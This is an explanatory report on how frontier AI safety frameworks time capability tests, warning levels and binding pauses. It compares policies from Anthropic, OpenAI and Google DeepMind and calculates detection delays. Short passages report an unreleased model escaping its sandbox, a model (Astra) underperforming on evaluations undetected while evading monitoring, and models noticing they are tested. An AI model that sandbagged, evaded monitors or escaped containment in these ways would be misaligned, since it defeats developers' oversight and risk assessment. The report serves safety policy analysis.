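# From a Crossed Threshold to a Binding Pause in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

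## What has to happen between a dangerous test result and a pause?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which the developer of a highly capable AI model lists abilities that would make the model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and commits in advance to a response if one of its models turns out to have them. The response may be tighter security, stronger safeguards against misuse, or a pause in the model's training or release. Before any of these takes effect, somebody has to test the model, interpret the result, take it to someone with the authority to act, and make sure that person's order is carried out on every machine running the model. Until then, the model may keep improving and people may keep using it.

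### How developers build and test a frontier model

A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of text and code, teaching it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity tracks this phase fairly well. It measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower scores are better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the company's internal scores on a fixed sample of code absent from the models' training data. The scores in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI says its models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Log-perplexity may miss significant gains that developers add after pretraining.

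Many of those gains come from reinforcement learning (RL), a later phase in which the developer gives the model tasks, often with tools such as a code interpreter, and rewards success. A model could therefore become able to carry out a long cyberattack during an RL run without any change in its pretraining score.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages, which are research, when the company trains and tests a model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); internal deployment, when employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment, when outsiders get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. The stages can overlap, since staff can work with an earlier copy of a model while a later one is still in training.

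Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A checkpoint stays fixed while the model keeps changing, so evaluators can test it without halting the run. But nobody measures what the model gains between tested checkpoints, and developers have different rules on when to test.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do when skilled people try hard to get the most out of it, which may be far more than it does for an ordinary user. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, described one such test in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. The model attempts a list of tasks relevant to copying itself and surviving without human help, and a 50 per cent success rate would count as an early sign of the ability. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test of something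 it can do, so evaluators may need a version that rarely refuses, as well as extra fine-tuning, tools and expert prompts. Anthropic warned that serious evaluations might take a lot of time for this reason.

Even careful testing of this kind can underestimate a model's capabilities, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, in a passage reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. A bad result can also mislead if the test was easier than the real task, and Anthropic's policy provided for an analysis of whether the evaluation had been too cautious. Much of the delay between a test score and an order to pause comes from trying to settle that question.

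### What developers promise

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires a response. Developers could instead base thresholds on training computation or estimated risk, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares these options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Training computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it. Estimated risk, which combines the probability and size of a harm, is the most direct measure. Aviation regulators can use it because they have long records of failures per flight hour, but AI developers have no such history. Capability falls between the two in ease of measurement and directness, and has become the most common choice.

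That choice makes thresholds less clear. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that developers use capability as a proxy for risk, and collects complaints that they define it loosely. He gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's framework that reasonable observers could interpret differently. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold as an open question. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is clearer about the scale of harm, defining "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

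The idea of such policies came from ARC Evals, now called METR. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals helped Anthropic write its policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, and published its own outline of the concept a few days after the policy's release. At a summit in Britain that November, Anthropic's chief executive argued that overall progress in AI is predictable but the arrival of a specific skill is not, so any new model might have a dangerous one (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). Anthropic's policy therefore follows an if-then rule, under which the company will neither deploy a model with certain dangerous capabilities nor train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. In May of that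 year, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They undertook to publish frameworks with thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, of which nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

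### Six moments and three stages

A hypothetical example helps separate the parts of the delay. Under a developer's framework, a model crosses a threshold if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer is partway through an RL run and tests one checkpoint every two weeks.

| Moment | What happens | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | The capability is present | Day 0: the model becomes able to complete such a break-in, and nobody knows it |
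| t1 | A test first shows it | Day 11: a checkpoint from day 9 completes the break-in on a test network |
| t2 | Staff recognise the result and pass it on | Day 14: an evaluator rules out a scoring error and reports a possible crossing to the safety committee |
| t3 | Someone with authority orders a pause | Day 18: the chief executive orders a halt to the run and to all internal use of the model |
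| t4 | The activity stops | Day 19: the last training job and the last internal copy shut down |
| t5 | Staff confirm the stop | Day 20: a security team checks every computing cluster and finds nothing still running |

The detection stage, from t0 to t2, lasts fourteen days here. The decision stage, from t2 to t3, takes four days, and the action stage, from t3 to t5, takes two. The full interval, t5 − t0, is therefore twenty days. The measured interval, t5 − t1, is only nine days because it leaves out the eleven days before any test showed the capability.

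A score can sit in a results file over a weekend before anyone reads it as a possible crossing, so t1 and t2 need separate dates. Similarly, t5 can come well after t4, because an engineer may believe that a run has stopped while a copy is still running in another cluster.

Nobody observes t0 directly. In the example, the previous checkpoint passed its test two weeks earlier, so staff can infer that the capability arose between the two checkpoints, but only if the earlier test was good enough to find it. If the evaluators had prompted the model badly, the capability may have been there for longer. There may also be no exact day on which the model crossed the threshold, because skill tends to grow gradually and the threshold is a description in words. A chronology based on test records can start no earlier than t1, so it gives only a minimum for the full interval.

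The order of events can also differ. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test result reached the trigger level and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, staff were to pause training first and analyse the risk afterwards. This moves t3 earlier, in principle almost to t2, so that the long argument about what the result means takes place while the model is no longer improving. If the analysis showed that the model had already passed the next level, staff were to lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) at once, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

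### What makes a pause binding

A pause is binding when the people running the model cannot refuse it and it lasts until stated conditions are met. Whether a particular pause is binding therefore depends on who can order it, who can refuse or overturn the order, and what ends it. The invented developer's chief executive ordered a pause, but it was not binding, because the chief executive could have refused and could restart the run the following week without showing that anything had changed.

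Real frameworks have similar gaps. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership can therefore decline a recommendation to stop.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a firmer condition for ending a pause. If a model came close to the next level of risk, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put the matching security measures in place. But the company could change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also said it could envisage substantially loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival state on course for a global catastrophe. A stated end condition is still useful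 because outsiders can see when a company departs from it.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He promised a longer delay if the company's safety and security work was still inadequate by then, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. However serious Anthropic is about the pause, it is voluntary, because the company imposed it, will judge its own progress and can end the wait. Amodei appears to see the limits of this approach, since he also called for regulators with the power to block training, internal deployment and commercial release where they find the risks unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

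OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Voluntary pauses are fragile because a company that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals every week, which gives it a motive to end the pause early or interpret the next test result leniently.

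### Training, internal use and release

"Pause" can refer to several different acts, including halting deployment and halting training. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated the two separately because they address different risks. Limits on deployment address risks from people using a model, including misuse by a company's own staff. Limits on training address risks from merely possessing the model, since thieves could steal it or it could escape during internal use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* allowed further development but not deployment of a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, and allowed neither for a model that scored above "high."

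Anthropic announced all three kinds of restraint in November 2026. The company delayed training of its next model, postponed the general release of some advanced models, and limited internal use of another while testing continued. Smaller research projects went on as before. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait before a newly trained model helps develop its successor, if the new model advances the company's capabilities. Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for such work.

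Anyone giving a figure for the length of an interval therefore has to specify which activity stopped. If the invented developer had only postponed its release, the RL run would have continued and the model might have become better at breaking into networks. Staff would still have had a working copy with the dangerous skill if the developer had halted only the run.

### Threshold crossings and incidents

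A developer may also pause because of an incident, meaning unauthorised behaviour by a model, such as leaving a sandbox or accessing a computer without permission. A threshold crossing concerns what a model is able to do, whether or not it has done it. Either can occur without the other, since a fairly weak model may delete files against instructions and a very capable one may be used for months without misconduct.

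OpenAI faced both in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, names the July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and, "separately", preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might meet the top cybersecurity threshold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published the same day, presents the pause in training as following an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox.

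For a threshold crossing, the clock starts at t0, which investigators can only estimate, while for an incident it starts with the first unauthorised action, which they may be able to date to the minute from logs even if staff discover it weeks later. Tests on checkpoints are meant to find capabilities. The natural way to catch misconduct is continuous monitoring, the automated watching of what a model does during training, testing or use. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings where they are deployed, including all internal deployments that use tools.

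An incident can still provide evidence of capability. If a model has broken out of a sandbox, it had the skill to do so by that date, so t0 for that skill cannot be later. Whether the skill amounts to a threshold crossing depends on how strong the sandbox was and what the framework describes.

Some pauses have no starting event. Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as a precaution taken to meet a higher standard, and said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. The delay shows that a company can choose to hold back a training run, but it has no t0 or t1 from which to measure a response.

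## How long can a capability go unmeasured when only checkpoints are tested?

A developer's testing schedule largely determines how long a dangerous capability can exist before any test shows it (the interval from t0 to t1). When developers test only at checkpoints, a model that becomes dangerous the day after one test goes unexamined until the next. Developers have tied the next test to the amount of computation used, the calendar or a planned release, and some have not committed to any interval.

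### Rules based on computation

The first frameworks relied mainly on effective compute, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, a run that uses it counts as twice as large. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required a test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

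That December, OpenAI promised to evaluate its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a minimum. Each round involved fine-tuning the model for dangerous capabilities, then testing it with and without its safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, was looser: the company aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

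Computation is a practical trigger for tests. Engineers know at any point how much a run has used, and they can work out before it starts when tests will be due. A model's average performance also improves fairly smoothly with computation during pretraining, so each doubling should bring a broadly similar improvement.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind later dropped their rules on how often to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found no testing frequency based on effective compute in version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025), and found that Google DeepMind had replaced its set intervals with a promise of "regular" evaluations. In 2023, OpenAI said it would continually update scorecards of its models' dangerous capabilities. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its explanation of the 2025 revision, the company renames them Capabilities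 Reports and promises to publish its findings with each frontier model release.

Anthropic kept its fourfold rule for longer, but in 2024 it extended the calendar limit from three months to six. Version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, instead commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with an assessment of overall risk and the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, keeps these reports and has a section on their scope and timing (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)).

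Outsiders can't infer how often the company tests from how often it reports. A report published in June may rely on a test from March, and a model that finishes training in July may not have its own report until autumn or winter. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. Such a review may correct a mistaken reading of the evidence, but it takes place after the tests and doesn't make them happen sooner.

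### How the companies scored

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One researcher scored the testing criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency between companies. To earn full marks for evaluation frequency, a company had to commit to repeating its tests regularly and making every effort to draw out the model's capabilities. It also had to set the interval between tests by both elapsed time and growth in effective compute, and explain its choice.

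| Company | Score for evaluation frequency | Commitment on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 100% | Fixed time intervals and growth in effective compute |
| Naver | 90% | Every three months, or when performance increases sixfold |
| Microsoft | 75% | At least every six months |
| G42 | 50% | Internal reports on evaluations at least every six months |
| Magic | 50% | Every three months |
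| Google DeepMind | 10% | "Regular" evaluations |
| Amazon | 0% | "Ongoing", including during training and before deployment |
| OpenAI | 0% | No frequency based on effective compute |
| Cohere, Meta, NVIDIA, xAI | 0% | No regular interval |

The median score for evaluation frequency is 5 per cent. It accounts for only 1.25 per cent of a company's overall mark in the study, so OpenAI was able to come second overall despite scoring zero on it.

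METR's assessment is more favourable, counting nine of the twelve policies as covering evaluation frequency. These include the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which Stelling and colleagues scored at 10 per cent or less. The two results are compatible because a policy can mention testing during training without saying how often. Amazon, for example, could keep its promise by testing every day or only once in the middle of a run.

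The scores are also a poor guide to the length of the delay. Magic promises tests twice as often as Microsoft but received a lower score, because the criterion rewards completeness and clear explanation as well as frequency. Stelling and colleagues assessed only published frameworks, so a company could score well even if it broke its promises, and would score badly if it tested every week without promising to. Anthropic's perfect score is for a version of its framework that it has since replaced.

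### The average wait between regular tests

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint for testing every Δ days, and a dangerous capability is equally likely to appear on any day. If it appears x days after the last checkpoint, it has to wait Δ − x days for the next one. The average over all values of x from 0 to Δ is

mean wait = (1/Δ) ∫₀^Δ (Δ − x) dx = Δ/2.

A capability that appears just after a checkpoint goes untested the longest, for Δ days. If each test then takes L days, the result arrives on average Δ/2 + L days after the capability appears, and at worst Δ + L days after.

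In the invented example of the model that learned to break into company networks, Δ was 14 days. The capability appeared nine days before the next checkpoint, which took two days to test, for a delay of eleven days. The average on that schedule would be nine. Delays are much longer on the three-month and six-month schedules that some companies have adopted:

| Days between tests | Two-day test: average / longest delay | 14-day test: average / longest delay |
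|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 / 16 days | 21 / 28 days |
| 90 | 47 / 92 days | 59 / 104 days |
| 180 | 92 / 182 days | 104 / 194 days |

A faster test helps a developer that tests every two weeks far more than one that tests twice a year, because almost all of the second developer's delay comes from the wait between tests.

Uneven intervals between tests lengthen the average time a capability goes unmeasured, since a capability is more likely to appear during a long gap than a short one. With tests on days 50 and 100 of a 100-day run, the average wait is 25 days. If the developer moves the earlier test to day 10, the average rises to 41 days.

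All these figures assume that a test finds the capability whenever it is present. If each test has an independent 50 per cent chance of missing it, the capability goes undetected for one extra interval on average, and the delay on the fortnightly schedule rises from 9 days to 23. The real delay is probably longer because the misses are unlikely to be independent. Evaluators who don't know how to get the best out of a model in one test are unlikely to have worked it out a fortnight later.

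### Why compute rules leave the longest gap at the end

Now suppose tests are due based on growth in effective compute. A run lasts 100 days, uses the same amount of computation every day and ends with 64 times the effective compute of the last model the developer tested. If a test is due each time effective compute grows fourfold, tests fall on about days 6, 25 and 100, and a capability gained on day 30 goes untested for 70 days. If a test is due at each doubling, tests fall on about days 3, 6, 13, 25, 50 and 100, and the same capability goes untested for 20 days.

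The gaps widen because each test requires a multiple of all the computation used so far. If a k-fold rule requires a test on day t, the next one falls on day kt. The longest possible gap is therefore the one that ends on the last day of the run, day T. The previous test was on day T/k, which leaves a gap of

T − T/k = T(1 − 1/k).

For a 100-day run, the longest gap between tests is 50 days under a twofold rule, 75 under a fourfold rule and 83 under a sixfold rule. The gap grows in proportion to the length of the run, so a 200-day run under a fourfold rule could go 150 days without a test.

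The fourfold rule spaces its tests poorly in this example. If the capability is equally likely to appear on any day, it goes unmeasured for 30 days on average. Three evenly spaced tests, on about days 33, 67 and 100, would reduce the average to 17 days and the maximum to 33.

The case for compute rules is stronger if capabilities are more likely to appear early in the run. This would happen if progress depends on how many times computation has doubled, because early doublings come quickly. If the capability is equally likely to appear during each doubling, the average wait under the fourfold rule falls to about 20 days, compared with 22 for evenly spaced tests. The longest wait under the fourfold rule is still more than twice as long as under evenly spaced tests.

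The length of the gap also depends partly on luck, because the size of the last tested model determines the test dates. With the same starting point, a sixfold rule would require tests on about days 9 and 56 and at the end of the run. The capability gained on day 30 would then go unmeasured for only 26 days, far less than under the stricter fourfold rule.

A 64-fold jump from one tested model to the next would be unusually large. If a new run lasts T days and is R times as large as the last tested model, the first test under a k-fold rule falls on day kT/R. When R is less than k, the run ends before that day, so the rule requires no test during training. For example, a run three times as large as the last tested model never triggers a fourfold rule. If that run lasted 100 days, a capability gained on day 40 would go unmeasured for 60 days, even if the developer chose to test at the end. A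 twofold rule would require a test on about day 67 and shorten the gap to 27 days. A three-month calendar limit, counted from the start of the run, would bring the end-of-run test forward by only about ten days.

thezvi worries that a company could satisfy safety requirements as a box-ticking exercise and so remove their value. A compute rule is open to this, because a developer that plans a run at 3.9 times the size of its last tested model can comply fully without testing anything until the end.

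### Why reinforcement learning upsets the clock

A compute rule works only if a large gain in ability requires a large increase in computation. Reinforcement learning (RL) weakens that connection. An RL run starts from a model whose pretraining already used a great deal of computation. If the RL run uses r times as much computation as pretraining did, the total rises to 1 + r times its earlier level. A rule that requires a test after a k-fold increase in total computation therefore takes effect only when r reaches k − 1.

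If a test is required only when total training computation has grown fourfold, the developer would have to use three times as much computation on RL as on pretraining before it had to test. If it used only a fifth as much on RL as on pretraining, the total would be 1.2 times its earlier level, well short of even a twofold trigger. During that RL training, the model could have practised thousands of hacking tasks and become much better at them.

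Effective compute is supposed to account for better training methods, so in principle a very productive RL run should count as a larger one. But to make that adjustment, the developer has to test how much the model has improved, so the rule for when to test would depend on test results.

A model can even become more capable without further training. Stelling and colleagues note that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often perform better when given more computation at the time of use. Better software around a model can also improve its performance, for example by letting it run code or divide a long task into steps. A model that passed its safety tests in January might therefore fail them in June without any change to its weights.

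Only tests run on a fixed schedule would catch this kind of improvement. For this reason, Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, and says it will look at gains from fine-tuning and tools. Most companies are less specific. Seven of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for explaining how their capability assessments account for improvements after training.

### Tests that come only before release

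Some developers tie their most thorough tests to a public release. Amazon, for example, promises to evaluate its models' maximal capabilities before deployment. This protects the public from an untested model, but the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks before the tests.

Suppose the developer of the 100-day run lets its staff use the model as soon as training ends, starts its pre-release tests on day 160 and needs 14 days to complete them. The model gains the capability on day 30, but the developer doesn't discover it until day 174, 144 days later. Employees and internal systems have had access to the model for the last 74 of those days. If the developer had tested the finished model before allowing internal use, it would have had the result on day 114 and avoided that exposure.

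Late testing also conflicts with what some frameworks require. According to the text reproduced by METR, version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the top threshold, Critical, regardless of release plans. OpenAI cannot apply that rule on time unless it tests for Critical capabilities during development. The safety review it now requires before internal deployment should help if it includes an up-to-date capability test, but it would still come too late for a capability that appeared early in a long training run.

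Anthropic's Risk Reports have a related weakness. GovAI explains that they cover all of the company's publicly deployed models, but an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Anthropic therefore has to know a good deal about an internal model before its policy requires a report on it.

### Why developers test checkpoints anyway

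Testing only checkpoints makes sense despite these gaps, mainly because of cost. Preparing a model for a serious test is expensive, and some tests need outside experts in fields such as virology. Halving the average wait before a capability is measured means running twice as many of these tests.

Checkpoints also make results easier to compare. Evaluators can give the same tasks to copies saved in March and April and attribute most of the difference in scores to the model. Another team can repeat a test that gave a surprising result on the same copy. This would be much harder with a model that was still learning.

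Some tests also need the model to stay the same for a long time. To find out whether a model helps novices with biological work, researchers may compare people who have access to it with people who don't. If the model changed every few days, participants at the start and end of the trial would be using different systems. METR gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic assessed with such trials, with tests of how well the model could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and with LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A developer can run a set of questions automatically on each checkpoint, but it cannot recruit a new group of novices each time.

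OpenAI's framework similarly distinguishes automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, from the "deep dives" it uses to check their findings. Deep dives can include attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities, assessments by independent evaluators, and laboratory studies in biology. OpenAI describes some of this third-party work as resource-intensive.

Companies' frameworks are less informative about how long thorough testing takes. Anthropic's version 2.2 required experts to try to defeat a model's safeguards, but deliberately did not specify how many hours they should spend. Stelling and colleagues' criteria for capability testing cover its frequency, its quality, and the involvement of outsiders, but not the number of days between saving a checkpoint and reporting a result. A developer could therefore earn full marks for its schedule and still take two months to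 complete each test.

The 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try before a new model helps to develop its successor, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed, offer some indirect evidence of how long testing might take. If testing the checkpoint from day 25 of the 100-day run took up the whole of a 14-day wait, the result would arrive on day 39, by which time the model would have had 56 per cent more training computation than the tested checkpoint. If it took 90 days, the result would arrive on day 115, after the run had finished.

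Slow tests can also overlap. Under the twofold rule, the tests due on days 3, 6 and 13 would all be in progress at once if each took 14 days. The developer would need three teams, or would have to delay some tests and lose part of the benefit of a stricter schedule.

A sensible compromise is to run a quick automated test often and bring in experts when the score looks worrying. With a one-day test every week, a new capability would trigger the alarm after an average of 4.5 days. A 14-day expert test started then would finish after 18.5 days on average, compared with 59 days if the developer relied on expert tests every three months. The developer could save more time by setting the alarm below the capability threshold.

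However, the weekly test shortens the delay only if it measures the right skill. A set of short hacking exercises might not reveal that a model can now plan and carry out an attack lasting several days. The capability would then go undetected until the next scheduled expert test, and the delay could still reach 104 days.

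## Can an earlier warning level make up for the delay?

A developer can allow for slow testing by responding at a warning level, a test score low enough that the model will still be below the capability threshold when the pause takes effect. The score has to be lower if the model improves quickly or the developer takes a long time to notice the warning and pause.

### How wide the margin has to be

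Suppose a capability doubles every d days. The model may pass the warning level as much as a full test interval, Δ days, before the next checkpoint. The test then takes L days (including any time staff spend checking the result), the decision to pause takes D days, and the action takes A days. If C is the threshold and W is the warning level, the margin between them, counted in doublings, must satisfy

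log₂(C/W) ≥ (1/d) × (Δ + L + D + A).

The right-hand side is the growth rate multiplied by the total delay. For example, a capability might double every 122 days, or about four months, while its developer tests every 30 days and needs seven days for each test, three to decide and one to act. The total delay is then 41 days, or 0.34 of the doubling time. The capability grows by a factor of about 1.26 in that time, so the warning level has to be at most about 79 per cent of the threshold.

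Growth may be faster than that. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, the model improves by a factor of 1.38 over the 41 days, and the warning level falls to 73 per cent.

| Testing schedule | Total delay | Highest safe warning level, 122-day doubling | Highest safe warning level, 89-day doubling |
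|---|---|---|---|
| Every 14 days (the invented developer) | 25 days | 87% | 82% |
| Every 30 days, seven-day test | 41 days | 79% | 73% |
| Every 90 days, 14-day test | 108 days | 54% | 43% |
| Every 180 days, 14-day test | 198 days | 32% | 21% |

The last two rows also include three days to decide and one to act. A developer that tests twice a year would have to respond when a model has a third of the dangerous ability, or a fifth at the faster rate.

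The model would be over the threshold by the time the developer stopped in half of all cases if the warning level allowed only for the average wait for the next test, instead of the longest. The average wait is half the interval between tests, so the developer that tests every 30 days could set its warning level at 86 per cent on this basis.

These percentages only make sense on a scale where doubling is meaningful. If the threshold is the ability to complete ten-hour hacking tasks, a warning level of 79 per cent is the ability to complete tasks of just under eight hours. Exam scores are different because a model that gets 60 per cent of questions right can't double its score. Evaluators who use an exam have to work out what a model at 79 per cent of the threshold capability would score.

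METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, asks developers to publish two scores. The first is the best estimate of what a model at the capability threshold would score. The second is an "early warning threshold", a score below which the developer is confident that the model has not reached the capability threshold. The gap between the two scores covers uncertainty about what the test measures. It does not automatically cover growth in capability before the next test, so the developer has to add a margin for that separately.

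### If the model improves faster than expected

The 89-day and 122-day figures describe trends across models, most of which came out months apart. A model could improve much faster during a single training run than these trends suggest.

Suppose a developer's models double in ability every 122 days on average, but each doubling happens within a 40-day reinforcement learning run. With the same 41-day delay, the model would slightly more than double in ability before the pause took effect. The warning level would have to be 49 per cent of the threshold instead of 79 per cent.

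Smaller errors matter too. If the developer assumes a doubling every 122 days and the true figure is 89 days, the model gets from the warning level to the threshold in 30 days. The pause takes effect 11 days later, when the model is 9 per cent over the threshold.

A cautious developer would therefore assume the fastest growth it thinks plausible. It could also look for signs of an unusual jump in capabilities. In version 2 of its framework, Google DeepMind said it intended to evaluate any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities over its predecessors. Where appropriate, it would also assess the likelihood of such capabilities before and during training. This helps if the jump shows up in general performance, but a model trained mainly on hacking may not look exceptional on other tasks.

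### If the test score is too low

A warning level also depends on how well the test measures what the model can do. Attackers may later find prompts, software or tools that the evaluators missed. If these could make the model 1.5 times as capable, the warning level has to fall from 79 per cent of the threshold to 53 per cent. That adjustment is equivalent to 71 days of growth at the slower rate, more than the 41 days it takes to test and pause.

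Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing models with the kind of software and computing power that people are likely to use with them. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that the company's evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because the company doesn't expect any other group to try much harder at that than it does.

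METR's template has a stricter standard. Evaluators can rule out a capability if the model still fails a prerequisite task after the kind of effort a malicious actor with full access might make. That effort could include fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks or having several copies work together.

Tests can also saturate, meaning that models do so well that higher scores no longer reveal much. METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the warning level is 79 per cent of the threshold, those tasks could therefore give reliable warning only for thresholds up to about 20 hours. For a threshold of 40 hours, evaluators would need to recognise a model with a time horizon of about 32 hours, twice the limit of reliable measurement.

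Making the test harder may create the opposite problem. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's cybersecurity test, but it solved none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. Scores on the first version have almost no room to rise, and a score of zero on the second could mean that a model is about to solve its first challenge or is nowhere near doing so. A good warning test needs tasks of intermediate difficulty, and evaluators have to keep replacing them as models improve.

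A model might even do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. A wider margin offers little protection against this, because a model that controls its own score can stay below any warning level. Developers would have to find other evidence of what the model can do.

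Models may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that Google's latest frontier model is much more aware of evaluations, but finds evidence both for and against this affecting its results.

### Predicting the result before the test

A developer could save time by predicting a capability from smaller models or earlier checkpoints instead of waiting to measure it. Under METR's template, the developer fits scaling laws, curves that relate test performance to training computation, and uses them to forecast how much more computation its models would need to exceed each threshold. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer must argue in writing that the next round of training will not cross a threshold without the necessary safeguards in place, and an outside organisation must approve the argument.

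Forecasting would be a considerable improvement on waiting for a checkpoint, since the warning could come before the run starts. But METR doesn't specify how accurate the forecasts have to be, and even a modest error can use up the margin between the warning level and the threshold. If a forecast could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a model predicted to reach 70 per cent of the threshold could end up anywhere from 47 to 105 per cent. The developer could safely start the run only if the prediction was below 67 per cent.

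Some capabilities may be impossible to forecast this way, because a series of small models that all score zero provides no trend to extrapolate. Gemini 3 Pro's score of zero out of 13, for example, would not help predict when a successor will solve its first challenge. Amodei's 2023 warning that specific skills arrive unpredictably applies most strongly to abilities like these, where the model has to get every step of a long task right.

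Google DeepMind has relied on an earlier version of a model in a more modest way, running its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on a version of Gemini 3 Pro similar to the final one. It then checked the final version's general capabilities, ran a limited number of extra tests, and decided it did not need to repeat the full set. This is reasonable when the two versions are similar, but much riskier if the model has had weeks of specialised training in between.

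### What happened to Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* set a numerical buffer. The company promised "early warning evaluations" with a pass mark that would flag when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold, before the next round of tests. A footnote explains that the buffer matched the planned gap between tests. The company had to be confident that a model would pass the early warning tests before it came within a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level.

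A buffer equal to the interval between tests covers only that interval. If a model narrowly misses the warning level in one round, it could be almost at the critical level when the next round begins, with the testing, decision and action still to come. With a doubling every 122 days, a three-month buffer puts the warning level at 60 per cent of the critical level. Adding 11 days for the test, decision and action lowers it to 56 per cent. Google DeepMind may have intended a larger buffer, since it spoke only of passing "before" the critical level, but it did not say how much larger.

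Google DeepMind later dropped the numbers. Under version 3.1, an alert threshold still flags when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, but that assessment has no fixed date. The company does one before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if they have improved enough to undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. Without a fixed interval between assessments, outsiders can't calculate whether the buffer is wide enough.

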